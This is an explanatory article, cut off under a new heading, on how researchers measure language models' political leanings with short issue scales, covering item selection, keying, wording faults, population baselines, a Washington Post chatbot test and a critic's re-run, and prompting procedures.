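# Measuring the political stances of language models with short issue scales

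## What a short issue scale is and what it is meant to measure

A short issue scale is a set of roughly 5 to 30 questions on contested political issues whose answers add up to one score. Since late 2022, researchers, journalists and think tanks have put such questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out where a model's answers fall between left and right. Many of these scales were written or assembled for one particular test, and no representative group of people has ever answered them.

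A short issue scale might consist of eight statements about American politics. A tester would put each statement to a chatbot in a new conversation and allow only two answers, agree or disagree.

| Statement | Left answer | Chatbot's answer | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress should ban the sale of semi-automatic rifles. | agree | agree | 1 |
| Abortion should be legal for any reason in the first three months. | agree | agree | 1 |
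| The federal government should provide health insurance for everyone. | agree | agree | 1 |
| Universities should be free to consider race in admissions. | agree | disagree | 0 |
| States should keep the death penalty for murder. | disagree | disagree | 1 |
| The government should deport all immigrants who are in the country illegally. | disagree | disagree | 1 |
| Parents should get public money to pay for private schools. | disagree | agree | 0 |
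| The government should open more federal land to oil and gas drilling. | disagree | disagree | 1 |

Six of the chatbot's eight answers fall on the left, so it scores 6 out of 8, or 0.75. A newspaper could print the headline "Chatbot sides with the left on three issues out of four", which is accurate for these eight items. But most readers will apply it to politics in general and picture a chatbot well to the left of the average voter, a conclusion the table does not support.

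Real headlines have come about in much this way. For the Washington Post, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) put about two dozen questions to several models and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. Within days, Mediaite covered the story in *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (Schorr, 2026), and Fox News covered it in *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026). Mediaite's headline gives no baseline for "huge".

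### The parts of a scale

An item is one question or statement about one issue that the model answers. The issue is contested if each main political side's answer has substantial support. Keying an item means deciding which answer counts as left and which as right. The tester keyed the eight statements in the table so that agreeing is the left answer to four of them and the right answer to the other four.

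Keying takes judgment, and even people who know the subject can disagree about which side a statement belongs to. In *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025), two coauthors keyed 89 statements by hand. Their agreement was good but not perfect, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The raw score is the sum or mean of the coded answers, here 6 or 0.75, before any comparison with other respondents. On each issue, the answers show an expressed stance, which is the position they take under stated conditions. The definition includes the conditions because they can change a model's measured position. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) surveys earlier work and lists factors that researchers have found to have this effect, including paraphrase, answer format, the order of the labels, the identity of the user and the version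 of the model.

### Stance as a pattern of answers

A language model's political stance can be defined by its behaviour. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which compares 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters, uses "ideology" to mean the fairly stable pattern in a model's replies when it is asked political questions repeatedly. An analyst can place this pattern in the same left-right space as people's positions. The term does not imply that the model has beliefs or inner states. Political scientists already treat senators this way, estimating their ideology from roll-call votes without direct access to their thoughts. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of work that applies psychological testing to models, likewise uses "construct" to mean a systematic pattern of responses.

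The comparison with senators has limits, which Aldahoul and colleagues spell out. People feel some pressure to reconcile conflicting views, and a politician who contradicts himself in public pays for it. A model faces neither pressure, and whatever consistency its answers have is a by-product of training. Its answers also depend far more on how somebody asks. So on this account there is no single hidden ideology that a good enough questionnaire would uncover. There is a family of answer patterns, one for each role, wording and setting. (Aldahoul and colleagues told their models to answer as a voter, a legislator or a justice, and they attach that condition to their estimates, although leaving the role out changed their main conclusions little.)

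*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that models that described themselves as centrist gave answers that landed on the libertarian left of the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement online quiz with an economic and a social axis. On this behavioural view, neither stance is more real than the other, because the models were responding to two different requests. Anyone reporting a stance therefore has to name the request that produced it.

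Aldahoul and colleagues also write "ideology" rather than "political bias", the term used in most of the literature, because neutrality has no agreed definition. In statistics, bias is the distance between an estimate and the truth, so political bias would be the distance from neutrality. Some scholars doubt that neutrality exists. They argue, as Schaul reports, that a middle position is itself a position and tends to favour whichever side is already stronger.

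Faulborn and colleagues keep the word "bias" and give a model a score of zero if its net agreement with left-wing statements equals its net agreement with right-wing ones. This definition is clear, but the zero depends on which statements are used. Replacing the left-wing statements with milder ones that nearly everybody accepts moves the same model's score to the left, even though its stances haven't changed. The midpoint of the eight-item scale, 4 out of 8, also depends on the choice of statements. Calling the result an "ideology score" doesn't solve the problem, since people who read "ideology score: 6 out of 8" will still assume that the midpoint is neutral.

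A short issue scale only works if the model answers the questions. A base model has only learned to predict the next word in a large body of text, so it may continue a political statement with another statement or with nonsense. Developers train base models further, on worked examples and human feedback, to make the instruction-tuned models that people use in chatbots. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 of these conversational models and five base models. The conversational models failed to give a usable answer about 11 percent of the time on average, and the base models 42 percent of the time, so Rozado called the base-model results inconclusive. Some of the conversational models' failures were refusals. GPT-4 gave no usable answer a third of the time, mostly because it replied that it had no political preferences.

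### What a population baseline supplies

Suppose 2,000 randomly chosen American adults had answered the same eight statements. The distribution of their scores would be a population baseline for interpreting the chatbot's 6. If 20 percent of the adults scored 6 or more, the chatbot's answers are further left than those of 80 percent of the public. If 55 percent did, a 6 is ordinary. Aldahoul and colleagues had such a baseline because they took 46 questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large national survey given to 60,000 voters around each of the 2022 and 2024 elections.

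Most testers have less polling data to compare a model with. Sometimes polls exist for single items, but nobody has given the whole set to the same people. For example, Schaul could cite Gallup to show that most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, so a model that argues against it takes a minority position on that item. Schaul had no such figure for the total across all the questions.

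The tester can calculate the public's average score from separate polls on the eight items. If p₁ is the share of the public that gives the left answer to the first item, p₂ the share for the second, and so on, then the average is p₁ + p₂ + … + p₈, regardless of how answers to different items are correlated. The spread around that average does depend on those correlations, such as whether the people who give the left answer on guns also give it on abortion, and separate polls don't measure them.

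If exactly half the public gives the left answer to each of the eight statements, the average score is 4. If each person's answers were independent, like eight coin tosses, 37 people in 256 (about 14 percent) would score 6 or more. If everyone followed a party line on every statement, half would score 8 and half would score 0. A chatbot that scores 6 would therefore be further left than 86 percent of the public in the first case but only 50 percent in the second, even though the poll results for each statement are the same. Real publics fall between these two cases.

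For other scales, people have answered every question, but in another country or long ago. *Political Plasticity* (2026) starts from 20 questions that Lester published in 1996. Half are about economic freedom and half about personal freedom, and one is about whether the state should stop subsidizing art from taxes. Even complete answers from 1996 would be a poor guide to where a model stands relative to the public of 2026. Surveys from 2022 and 2024 will also become outdated, though more slowly.

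And sometimes there is nothing at all, as with the eight invented statements. A large number of users doesn't make up for this. Germans opened the Wahl-O-Mat, a website that matches voters with parties, more than 21 million times before the federal election of 2021, but those users were self-selected. The Political Compass Test has also been used worldwide, yet Faulborn and colleagues found little documentation of how its makers developed it or with whom they pretested the statements.

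A tester can then compare the score only with some other reference point, such as the scores of other models, the positions of parties or the answers of politicians. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) compared 66 models with 184 members of the Swiss National Council who had filled in the same questionnaire. This comparison shows where a model stands among Swiss politicians, but not among the Swiss population.

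### Why people use short scales anyway

Researchers use short issue scales mostly because they take less work than long ones. Faulborn and colleagues put 89 statements to 11 models in 30 versions, three times each, and had 88,110 responses to classify. With eight statements, the same design yields 7,920. A small team can check a good part of 7,920 responses by hand, which is impractical with 88,110, and can run the test again when a developer releases a new model. New models arrive every few weeks, much more often than national surveys.

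Surveys are also slow to take up new issues. A tester who wants to know how models respond to a dispute that began last month has to write the item, and no pollster will have asked it in exactly those words.

The missing baseline does the least harm in experiments. *Political Plasticity* used its questions, expanded from 20 to 200, to test how far instructions in a prompt could push a model's answers towards an ideology. It compared the same model's answers with and without those instructions. If the chatbot scores 6 without the instruction and 3 with it, the instruction moved its answers, whatever the public would have scored.

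### From quizzes to audits

Barmettler traces the finding that models lean left to a 2022 study of GPT-2 by Liu and colleagues. Interest in the subject grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Early tests used existing questionnaires. Rozado (2023), in *The Political Biases of ChatGPT*, gave the chatbot 15 political orientation tests. Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023), in *The political ideology of conversational AI*, used voting advice applications, which are online tools such as the Wahl-O-Mat. *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how the Wahl-O-Mat works: the user marks each statement with agree, neutral or disagree, and the site ranks the parties by how closely their official positions match the user's answers. Hartmann and colleagues used 38 German statements, 30 Dutch ones and the 62 from the Political Compass Test. They repeated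 many of these in altered forms, for a total of 630 prompts, and compared the answers with party positions and election results.

Some researchers wrote their own sets of statements in the same months. For *The politics of AI*, researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, tested ChatGPT in April 2023. They gave it a series of assertions, each followed by its opposite in a new chat, and told it to answer only "Support" or "Not support".

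Later studies were larger, and some questioned the tests themselves. Rozado's 2024 study included 2,640 completed tests. In 2025, Faulborn and colleagues compared the Political Compass Test with statements from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, and concluded that the test exaggerates the lean of some models. By 2026, audits used many different methods. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 24 issues with five prompting techniques, while *Whose Side Are You On?* replaced the questionnaire with politicians' social media posts and had models rate and reply to them.

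On 23 July 2025 US President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies only to models that federal agencies buy, and requires their developers to have followed two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the second, models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into the outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) explained how agencies should comply in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies may ask vendors for the results of bias evaluations, and OMB's example is a test with pairs of prompts on political topics.

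The rules were still changing in the autumn of 2026. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, issued a contract clause that mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause still reserves the government's right to run automated assessments for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". Three weeks later, the Pentagon sent contract templates for enforcing the principles, with a reminder that compliance is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

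Neither Trump's order nor the OMB memorandum specifies a test or a score that would count as neutral. An automated assessment needs a set of prompts and a rule for scoring the replies, and a short issue scale is about the simplest way to provide both. But it fits the order badly, because the order concerns what developers do intentionally, and a list of answers can't establish intent.

### Reliability and validity

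Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same score. A tester can repeat it by giving the same chatbot the same eight statements on another day, and the differences between those scores are run-to-run noise. In Rozado's 2024 study, with ten retakes of every test, the scores of conversational models typically varied by about 7 percent of their average. A tester could also repeat the measurement with eight other, equally suitable statements. The difference that makes is item sampling error, which retaking the same test cannot measure. In the example, replacing two of the statements that drew a left answer with two that the chatbot happens to answer on the right lowers the score from 6 to 4.

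Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score, so the same 6 out of 8 can be valid for one conclusion but not another. Concluding that the chatbot gave the left answer to six of these statements under these conditions requires little evidence beyond the transcript. Concluding that it leans left also requires evidence that the eight statements represent politics at large. Perfect reliability wouldn't provide that evidence. The Political Compass Test includes the statement "Astrology accurately explains many things", and a model could answer it the same way a thousand times without revealing much about its politics. Predicting what the model will do with a real political decision requires still more evidence. The models Barmettler tested sided mostly with the left on the Swiss questionnaire, but when a smaller group of them voted on actual referendums, most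 agreed best with parties of the centre and centre-right.

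## Choosing the issues and writing the questions

Whether eight statements can represent politics at large depends on how the tester chooses them. A tester who writes down the first eight disputes that come to mind will mostly choose issues that were recently in the news and word them as their usual newspapers do. To make this less likely, the tester can work in a fixed order: state the domain, list candidate issues, drop uncontested ones, write the statements, balance their keying, and ask people of different politics to review them.

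### From a domain to a list of issues

A domain is a country, a year and a part of politics. The country matters because a statement that divides the parties in one place can unite them in another. Americans disagree about government health insurance for everyone, while Conservative prime ministers in Britain have long promised to protect the National Health Service. The year matters because parties change positions. In the United States, a tester would have scored opposition to tariffs as the right-wing answer in 2006, but support for tariffs is the better choice in 2026, under a Republican president who imposes them.

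Faulborn and colleagues score economic and cultural statements separately, because researchers have found that two dimensions describe the American public's political views better than one. Of the eight invented statements, five concern social issues (rifles, abortion, admissions, the death penalty and deportation) and three are roughly economic (health insurance, private schools and drilling). None concerns taxes, wages, trade or war. The total score therefore unintentionally gives social issues five eighths of the weight.

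A taxonomy makes such gaps visible. Political scientists have built several to classify laws, manifestos and party positions. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, drew on three: the Comparative Agendas Project, the Manifesto Project and the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. They chose five domains (economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy) with six subdomains each, and had GPT-4.1 write 15 policy questions for every subdomain, 450 in all. This list still has gaps, since neither abortion nor gun control has its own subdomain.

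Other testers choose issues by salience, the amount of attention an issue gets. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford who chose 30 of the most salient issues in American politics and asked about 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of chatbots' answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that the researchers also asked these people what else they would ask a chatbot, and added some of their suggestions. The topics include transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. The Washington Post later took its questions from this study.

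The more topics a short scale covers, the less room it has for the most salient ones. In *The content and formulation of statements in Voting Advice Applications*, Van Camp, Lefevere and Walgrave coded 954 statements from 26 of these tools, used in nine countries for elections between 2002 and 2012. Where they could compare the statements with party manifestos, the economy took up 23 percent of the manifestos and 4 percent of the statements. The builders wanted a wide range of topics, so small issues got nearly as much room as large ones. That is defensible for a tool with 30 statements. A tester with eight statements has to leave out most of politics, whether they favor breadth or salience, and should at least report what is missing.

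### Screening for contested issues

An issue can be prominent without being contested. For example, an American president can put the annexation of foreign territory in the news for weeks while most of the president's own party opposes it. Nearly everybody would then agree with the left-wing answer to a question about annexation.

One screening rule keeps an item only if at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right answer. A critic of the Washington Post's test used this rule in a re-run of the test, which is the main case below. The rule removes fringe positions, but it can keep items on which large majorities of both parties give the left answer. For example, an item passes if 90 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans give the left answer and the other 30 percent of Republicans give the right answer. If the parties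 are equally large, 80 percent of their members give the left answer. On eight such items the average partisan would score 6.4, and the chatbot that scored 6 would be slightly to the right of that average.

An item can pass even if its key is reversed. If 30 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans give the answer keyed as left, both parties meet the threshold, but that answer is really the Republican one. The tester must therefore also check that more Democrats than Republicans give the left answer, preferably by a wide margin.

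A second rule is to choose positions with moderate support among the public as a whole. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used it to choose 10 positions from YouGov polls for an experiment on British adults. They avoided positions with very high or very low initial support, and sought a range of policy areas and a balance of liberal and conservative positions. If 95 percent of people already agree with a statement, a persuasive chatbot has almost no room to raise the figure. Similarly, an item on a short issue scale can't distinguish between models if they all answer it the same way.

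But moderate support doesn't show that an issue divides left from right. The public could be evenly split on whether to stop changing the clocks twice a year, and so could each party. The item would pass the test of moderate support, but neither answer would be clearly the left one. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) handled differences of this kind by using public opinion research to sort its topics into highly polarized and less polarized groups, so readers can look at each group separately.

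Both rules use population data for each item. A scale described as having no population baseline may therefore still have been built from polls on each item, even though no sample of people has taken the whole scale. The public's average score can be calculated from the same poll percentages, so there is little reason to leave it out of the published results. However, the polls must use nearly the same wording as the items, as the wording experiments below show.

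When no polls exist, a tester must rely on party positions or expert judgement, as makers of voting advice applications routinely do. The Belgian Doe de Stemtest drops any statement on which all parties agree, and the Dutch StemWijzer prefers statements that separate the parties well. Van Camp and colleagues found that 93 percent of the statements they coded set at least one party apart from the others. However, a fifth of those set only a single party apart, and in about a quarter of these cases that party had 5 percent of the electorate or less. Disagreement between parties therefore shows only that at least one party holds each position.

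In a two-party country, the tester could ask a few experts from each side whether a mainstream candidate of their party would defend the party's answer in a general election. The experts would be guessing the percentages that a poll would measure, though they follow politics far more closely than most voters do. This is the weakest of the three rules, but it is the only one available for a dispute that began last month. It works best if the experts write down their guesses before anyone has seen a model's answers.

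These rules don't exclude items about settled facts. "Human activity is the main cause of global warming" could easily pass a 30 percent rule, because partisans can disagree about facts too. A model that answers correctly would then get a point for leaning left. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* objected that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or with universal human rights. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers behind the Post's questions, told Schaul that most political questions, such as the death penalty, have no known true answer, and that people have to combine the facts with their values. A tester should remove a question like "What does the evidence say about vaccines?" because it does have a known answer, however strongly the parties disagree about it.

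The bias from unsuitable items is easy to calculate. Let f be the share of items on which any sensible model gives the left answer, and let s be the share of left answers a given model gives on the rest. The model's score is then f + (1 − f) × s. If a third of the items are unsuitable, a model that splits evenly on the contested items (s = 0.5) scores 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.67, and appears to side with the left two times out of three.

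Unsuitable items also reduce the differences between models' scores. Two models that differ by 0.6 on the contested items differ by only 0.4 on the full scale. Adding fringe positions from the left, such as abolishing all prisons, would move the even-handed model's score back towards 0.5, but it would reduce the differences further.

### Faults in the wording

A question about a contested issue can still be badly worded. The Post's set included "Should the government decide what classes colleges teach or should academic freedom prevail?" The second option is loaded, because few conservatives would say they oppose academic freedom, even if they want elected officials to have some say over public universities. A fairer version would ask whether state legislatures should have a say in which courses public universities offer, or whether the universities should decide alone.

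Loaded wording affects what models write. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test of the company's models on about 500 prompts of varying political slant, covering 100 topics. The models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on charged ones. A scale full of charged items would thus partly measure how models react to charged language.

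Some statements combine two questions. In 2011 the Swiss tool Smartvote included a question on whether Switzerland should legalise the consumption of hard and soft drugs as well as their possession for personal use. A voter who would legalise cannabis but not heroin has no correct answer. Van Camp and colleagues found this fault in 17 percent of statements overall and in nearly a third of those from the Austrian tool Wahlkabine. Their strict count includes statements that give a reason for the proposal. A model that agrees with "The state should raise fuel taxes to protect the climate" may be agreeing with the tax or with the reason.

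Examples inside a statement cause similar trouble. The 2002 German Wahl-O-Mat included the statement that gay marriages should have the same rights as heterosexual ones, with the adoption of children as an example. Anyone with doubts about adoption could reject the whole statement for that reason.

Vague quantities are more common, at 19 percent of statements, and harder to notice. StemWijzer once included the statement that repeat offenders should be punished more heavily. People who think present sentences are right and people who think they are already too harsh may both give the same answer, "disagree".

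The eight-item scale has this fault in its last statement, that the government should open more federal land to oil and gas drilling. The tester codes "disagree" as left, so the position that drilling policy should stay as it is gets the same point as the position that drilling should end. The statement that the government should deport *all* immigrants who are in the country illegally has a related fault. A conservative who would deport criminals and recent arrivals but spare people who came as small children has to disagree, and the tester codes that as left too. The chatbot disagreed with both statements, so two of its six left answers fit a moderate or even fairly conservative position about as well as a left-wing one.

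Naming a definite policy makes a vague statement more useful. All parties agree that "Environmental pollution should be tackled" and differ over the means, so a voter learns almost nothing from the statement. A statement that all nuclear plants should close by a given year is much clearer. But Van Camp and colleagues warn that every added detail is another thing to disagree with. Somebody who wants the plants closed five years later must choose between two misleading answers. A long scale can split such a statement into two, but a scale of eight items usually doesn't have room.

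### What a negation does to the answer

Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that people don't treat "forbid" as the exact opposite of "allow". Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues (2016), in *Positive vs. Negative*, recount the first experiment. Rugg asked half of a sample whether public speeches against democracy should be forbidden, and 54 percent said yes. Rugg asked the other half whether such speeches should be allowed, and 75 percent said no. Support for free speech was therefore at most 46 percent with "forbid" and at most 25 percent with "allow". This issue could have passed a screen for at least 30 percent support on each side if the question used "forbid", but would have failed if it used "allow".

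Holleman and colleagues tested such contrasts in a voting advice application that people were using to decide how to vote in the 2014 Dutch municipal elections. Kieskompas, which built the tool, and the city of Utrecht put 30 statements online. The researchers made alternative versions of the questionnaire by reversing 16 of the statements. Six reversals replaced a word with its opposite, so some users read that the most polluting cars should be "allowed in" the city centre and others read that they should be "banned from" it. The other ten used an explicit negation such as "not". The website assigned visitors to versions at random, and the analysis covered 31,112 of them.

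On average, the wording hardly mattered. Holleman and colleagues recoded the five-point answers so that a higher number always meant a more favourable view of the subject, such as polluting cars. The mean rose from 3.03 with positive wording to 3.08 with words like "ban", and from 2.98 to 3.00 with explicit negations. People were slightly more inclined to reject a negative statement than to accept the equivalent positive one. The effect was largest among the least educated and least interested users, and nearly vanished among the most educated and most interested.

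Answers to individual statements shifted much more. For contrasts like "allow" and "ban", the estimated effect for 80 percent of questions lay between −0.59 and +0.69 points on the five-point scale, and for explicit negations between −0.73 and +0.78. Most of these shifts cancel out across a large set of statements, but on a short scale the choice of verb in one or two statements can affect the overall result. Holleman and colleagues also note that earlier surveys found larger effects with yes/no answers than with finer scales, and the eight-item scale allows only agree or disagree.

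These results come from Dutch voters and don't carry over directly to language models. Putting each statement to a model in both its original and opposite forms shows whether the wording affects its answers. Faulborn and colleagues did this for all 89 of their statements, using GPT-4 to write the opposites and checking each by hand. They do not count a model as biased on an issue if it agrees with both versions.

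Writing a true opposite of a statement takes care. One of their original statements praises a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament and elections. The reversed version says it is *crucial* to have a democratic leader who works with parliament and answers to the people. A person could disagree with both, rejecting the strong leader but finding "crucial" too strong. Adding "not" to the original would give an exact opposite, but disagreeing with it would be a double negative.

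### Balanced keying

People tend to agree with statements put to them, and a model may too. Suppose a chatbot has no political lean and, without this tendency, would agree with half of all statements. Now suppose the tendency raises its chance of agreeing with any statement by 0.2.

If agreeing is the left answer to all eight items, the chatbot's expected score rises from 0.5 to 0.7. It gains 1.6 points out of 8 and looks clearly left-wing. Had the tester written the same eight issues as right-wing statements, its expected score would fall to 0.3. With four statements keyed each way, the chance of a left answer rises by 0.2 on four items and falls by 0.2 on the other four, and the expected score stays at 0.5. In general, with L items on which agreeing is the left answer and R items on which it is the right answer, a tendency of size a shifts the score by

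a × (L − R) / (L + R).

If six items point one way and two point the other, half of the original error remains (0.1). A tester who has to use such a set can remove the error by averaging each group separately and then giving the two averages equal weight. The net-agreement score of Faulborn and colleagues works this way.

Balanced keying also lets the tester check for a tendency to agree. The chatbot in the example agreed with three of the four left-wing statements and one of the four right-wing ones, four of the eight in all. Its answers show no sign of a habit of agreeing, and no part of its 0.75 score comes from one.

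The cancellation holds for the total score but not for the social and economic scores taken separately. Agreeing is the left-wing answer on three of the five social items and the right-wing answer on the other two, so a tendency to agree of 0.2 produces an error of +0.04 in the social score. Agreeing is the left-wing answer on only one of the three economic items, so the error there is about −0.07.

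It also assumes that the tendency to agree is equally strong on both kinds of statement, which is false for a model with firm views. Suppose a model agrees with 90 percent of left-wing statements and 10 percent of right-wing ones, which gives it a score of 0.9. A tendency to agree that would otherwise add 20 percentage points to each figure can raise the first only to 100 percent, while the second rises to 30 percent. The score falls to 0.85, so the model appears slightly more moderate than it is.

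### Reviewers from more than one side

The last check before testing is to have other people read the items. Fu and colleagues hired American workers online, kept those who passed a ten-item pretest, and asked them which of two answers to each question was further left. At least three people judged each question, and the majority agreed with the answer key on 93.5 percent of the 450 questions. The majority did not agree with the key on the other 29 or so, and if one such question is included in an eight-item scale, an eighth of the score is in doubt.

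These workers checked only the answer key, though, by judging which answer was further left. This is narrower than a review, because a question can pass the check while its wording favours one side. One question asks whether the better service of large technology companies is "a valid justification for allowing monopolistic practices". Almost anyone could identify the left-wing answer, but hardly any conservative would describe the right-wing answer in those words.

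In the Utrecht experiment, Kieskompas and the city went further by consulting all the political parties on the statements, and the parties also approved the altered versions. Each party had a reason to object to wording that made its position look bad. A small team can approximate this by asking two or three reviewers from each side to answer every item as a typical member of their party would, then say whether they would be content to see that answer printed under the party's name.

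### The Washington Post test and its re-run

The Post's test of June 2026 shows how much can depend on these steps. Schaul put 30 questions from the Dartmouth and Stanford study to six models and told them to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level, without using the first person or giving "the essay" a title. The original study used the same instruction but asked for longer answers. Schaul then sorted the answers by hand. To check for consistency, the Post asked every question five times and had a small OpenAI model sort the answers. Its sorting matched Schaul's in 98 percent of cases.

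The Decoder reports that 80 percent of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 percent for Gab's Arya, 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 percent for Grok 4.3 and 7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers from their models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said the test did not reflect how most people use its products.

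A critic then re-ran the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and posted the code and data online. The results with the Post's instructions were close to the published ones, so the Post's findings were repeatable. The critic then removed the word limit, then the remaining instructions, and finally every question that failed the 30 percent rule.

| Condition | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
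|---|---|---|
| As the Post published | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Re-run with the Post's instructions | similar | 38.0% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

In the last row, GPT-5.5 gave arguments from both sides in 81.1 percent of its answers and Claude in all of them.

We can infer from the percentages for the last step that 19 of the Post's 30 questions passed the screen. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 95 (15.8 percent is 15 answers, 81.1 percent is 77), and each question had five answers. The other 11 questions, more than a third of the total, failed a fairly lenient test of whether they were contested.

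One of the 11 was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, and the Post scored that as balance. The critic also objected to questions whose supposed right-wing answers were that Russia is an ally, that labor unions should be banned and that America needs authoritarianism. In each example the extreme answer is on the right, so a model that rejected extreme positions would look left-wing.

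The 11 fringe questions had a clear effect on the score. Without the Post's instructions, GPT-5.5 gave 51 left-only answers out of 150, and 36 of those were to fringe questions. Its answers were left-only 65 percent of the time on fringe questions, compared with 16 percent on the 19 contested ones. All 14 of Claude's left-only answers were to fringe questions.

Still, bad questions can't explain most of what the Post found with GPT-5.5. It gave left-only answers to 24 of the 30 questions. Even if those 24 included all 11 fringe questions, the model would have given left-only answers to 13 of the 19 contested questions, or 68 percent. The instructions mattered more. Removing them lowered the share of left-only answers by 46 points, and applying the screen then lowered it by another 18. A 30-word answer has little room for a second side. The critic also suspected that the word "essay" might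 invite a one-sided argument, but the differences between individual instructions were within the margin of error.

Another objection is that the critic chose the screen after the Post had published its results. The rule refers only to party support and not to any model's answers, which is a strength, but readers would have more reason to trust it if someone had fixed the list of 19 questions beforehand.

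The lean also persisted. A model that always describes both sides but recommends the left-wing policy would still be rated balanced under the Post's method, so the critic had the answers to the 19 questions scored again for any sign of preference. GPT-5.5 showed at least some preference for the left in 72.6 percent of its answers, though it failed to give right-leaning arguments serious consideration in only 21.1 percent. Claude showed some preference for the left in 29.5 percent of its answers, and all of those gave right-leaning arguments serious consideration. Overall, 67.4 percent of GPT-5.5's answers were left of centre, most of them moderately, and 10.5 percent were solidly left. The judges rated 81.1 percent of Claude's answers as even-handed.

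The judges were themselves language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, made by the same two companies as the models under test. As precautions, the critic had the two judges score each other's work, reviewed a sample by hand, and checked GPT-5.6 Sol against the Post's 180 original labels, of which it reproduced 178. That match is good evidence that a model can sort answers into left, right and both, but weaker evidence for the 72.6 percent figure, which depends on a finer judgement that the Post's reporter never made. If both judges lean mildly left, they could agree with each other and still miss some of that lean in the answers.

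## Putting the questions to the model

The tester in the example gave the chatbot each of the eight statements once, in one wording, with "agree" listed before "disagree". Many testers work this way, but it leaves open whether the score of 6 out of 8 reflects the chatbot or the way the tester asked.

A more careful tester keeps the separate conversations but words each statement in several ways, lists the answer options in both orders and repeats every combination. With four wordings, two orders and ten runs, eight statements produce 8 × 4 × 2 × 10 = 640 replies. The tester also records the exact version of the model and its settings, and decides beforehand how to treat replies that don't answer the question. Faulborn and colleagues paid 54 dollars for about 16,000 replies from two OpenAI models. At that price, 640 replies cost about two dollars.

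### Separate conversations and repeated runs

A chatbot produces each reply from the whole conversation so far. If the tester puts all eight statements in one conversation, the answers on rifles and abortion become part of the input for the answer on health insurance, and a run of left answers can make another one more likely. The eight answers then carry less information than eight separate ones would. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) avoided this when they gave the Political Compass Test to five models, sending each of the 62 statements in a separate request with only the instructions. Anyone who tests through an ordinary chat app also has to switch off its memory of earlier conversations.

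Repeated runs are necessary because a model usually picks its words partly at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the choice is. Aldahoul and colleagues set it to zero, and their models gave nearly the same answers every time (the median kappa, a measure of agreement between runs, was above 0.95). Repeating a test at temperature zero therefore adds very little information. Levy Yeyati and colleagues, who used a temperature of 0.5, point out that counting repeats at temperature zero as independent observations overstates the sample size.

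At higher temperatures, some models vary much more than others, so the right number of runs depends on the model. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the Political Compass Test ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4.1 got the same economic score all ten times, while MiniMax-01's scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 on an axis that runs from −10 to 10.

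A tester can also require a minimum level of consistency before counting replies as a stance. For *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (2024), Ceron, Falk and colleagues collected 30 replies to every prompt. They accepted a stance only if the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of positive replies was entirely below 45 percent or entirely above 55 percent, which takes about 22 matching replies out of 30. If the chatbot agrees with the statement on university admissions in 16 of 30 runs, it has no clear stance on admissions. A tester who asks only once will still record a 1 or a 0, and the table will not show that repeated replies were almost evenly split.

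The version matters because a developer can change a model without changing its public name. Levy Yeyati and colleagues saved the exact model identifier returned with every reply, along with the time and the settings. Without such a record, a later tester who gets a different score can't tell whether the model has changed or only the method.

### The order of the answers

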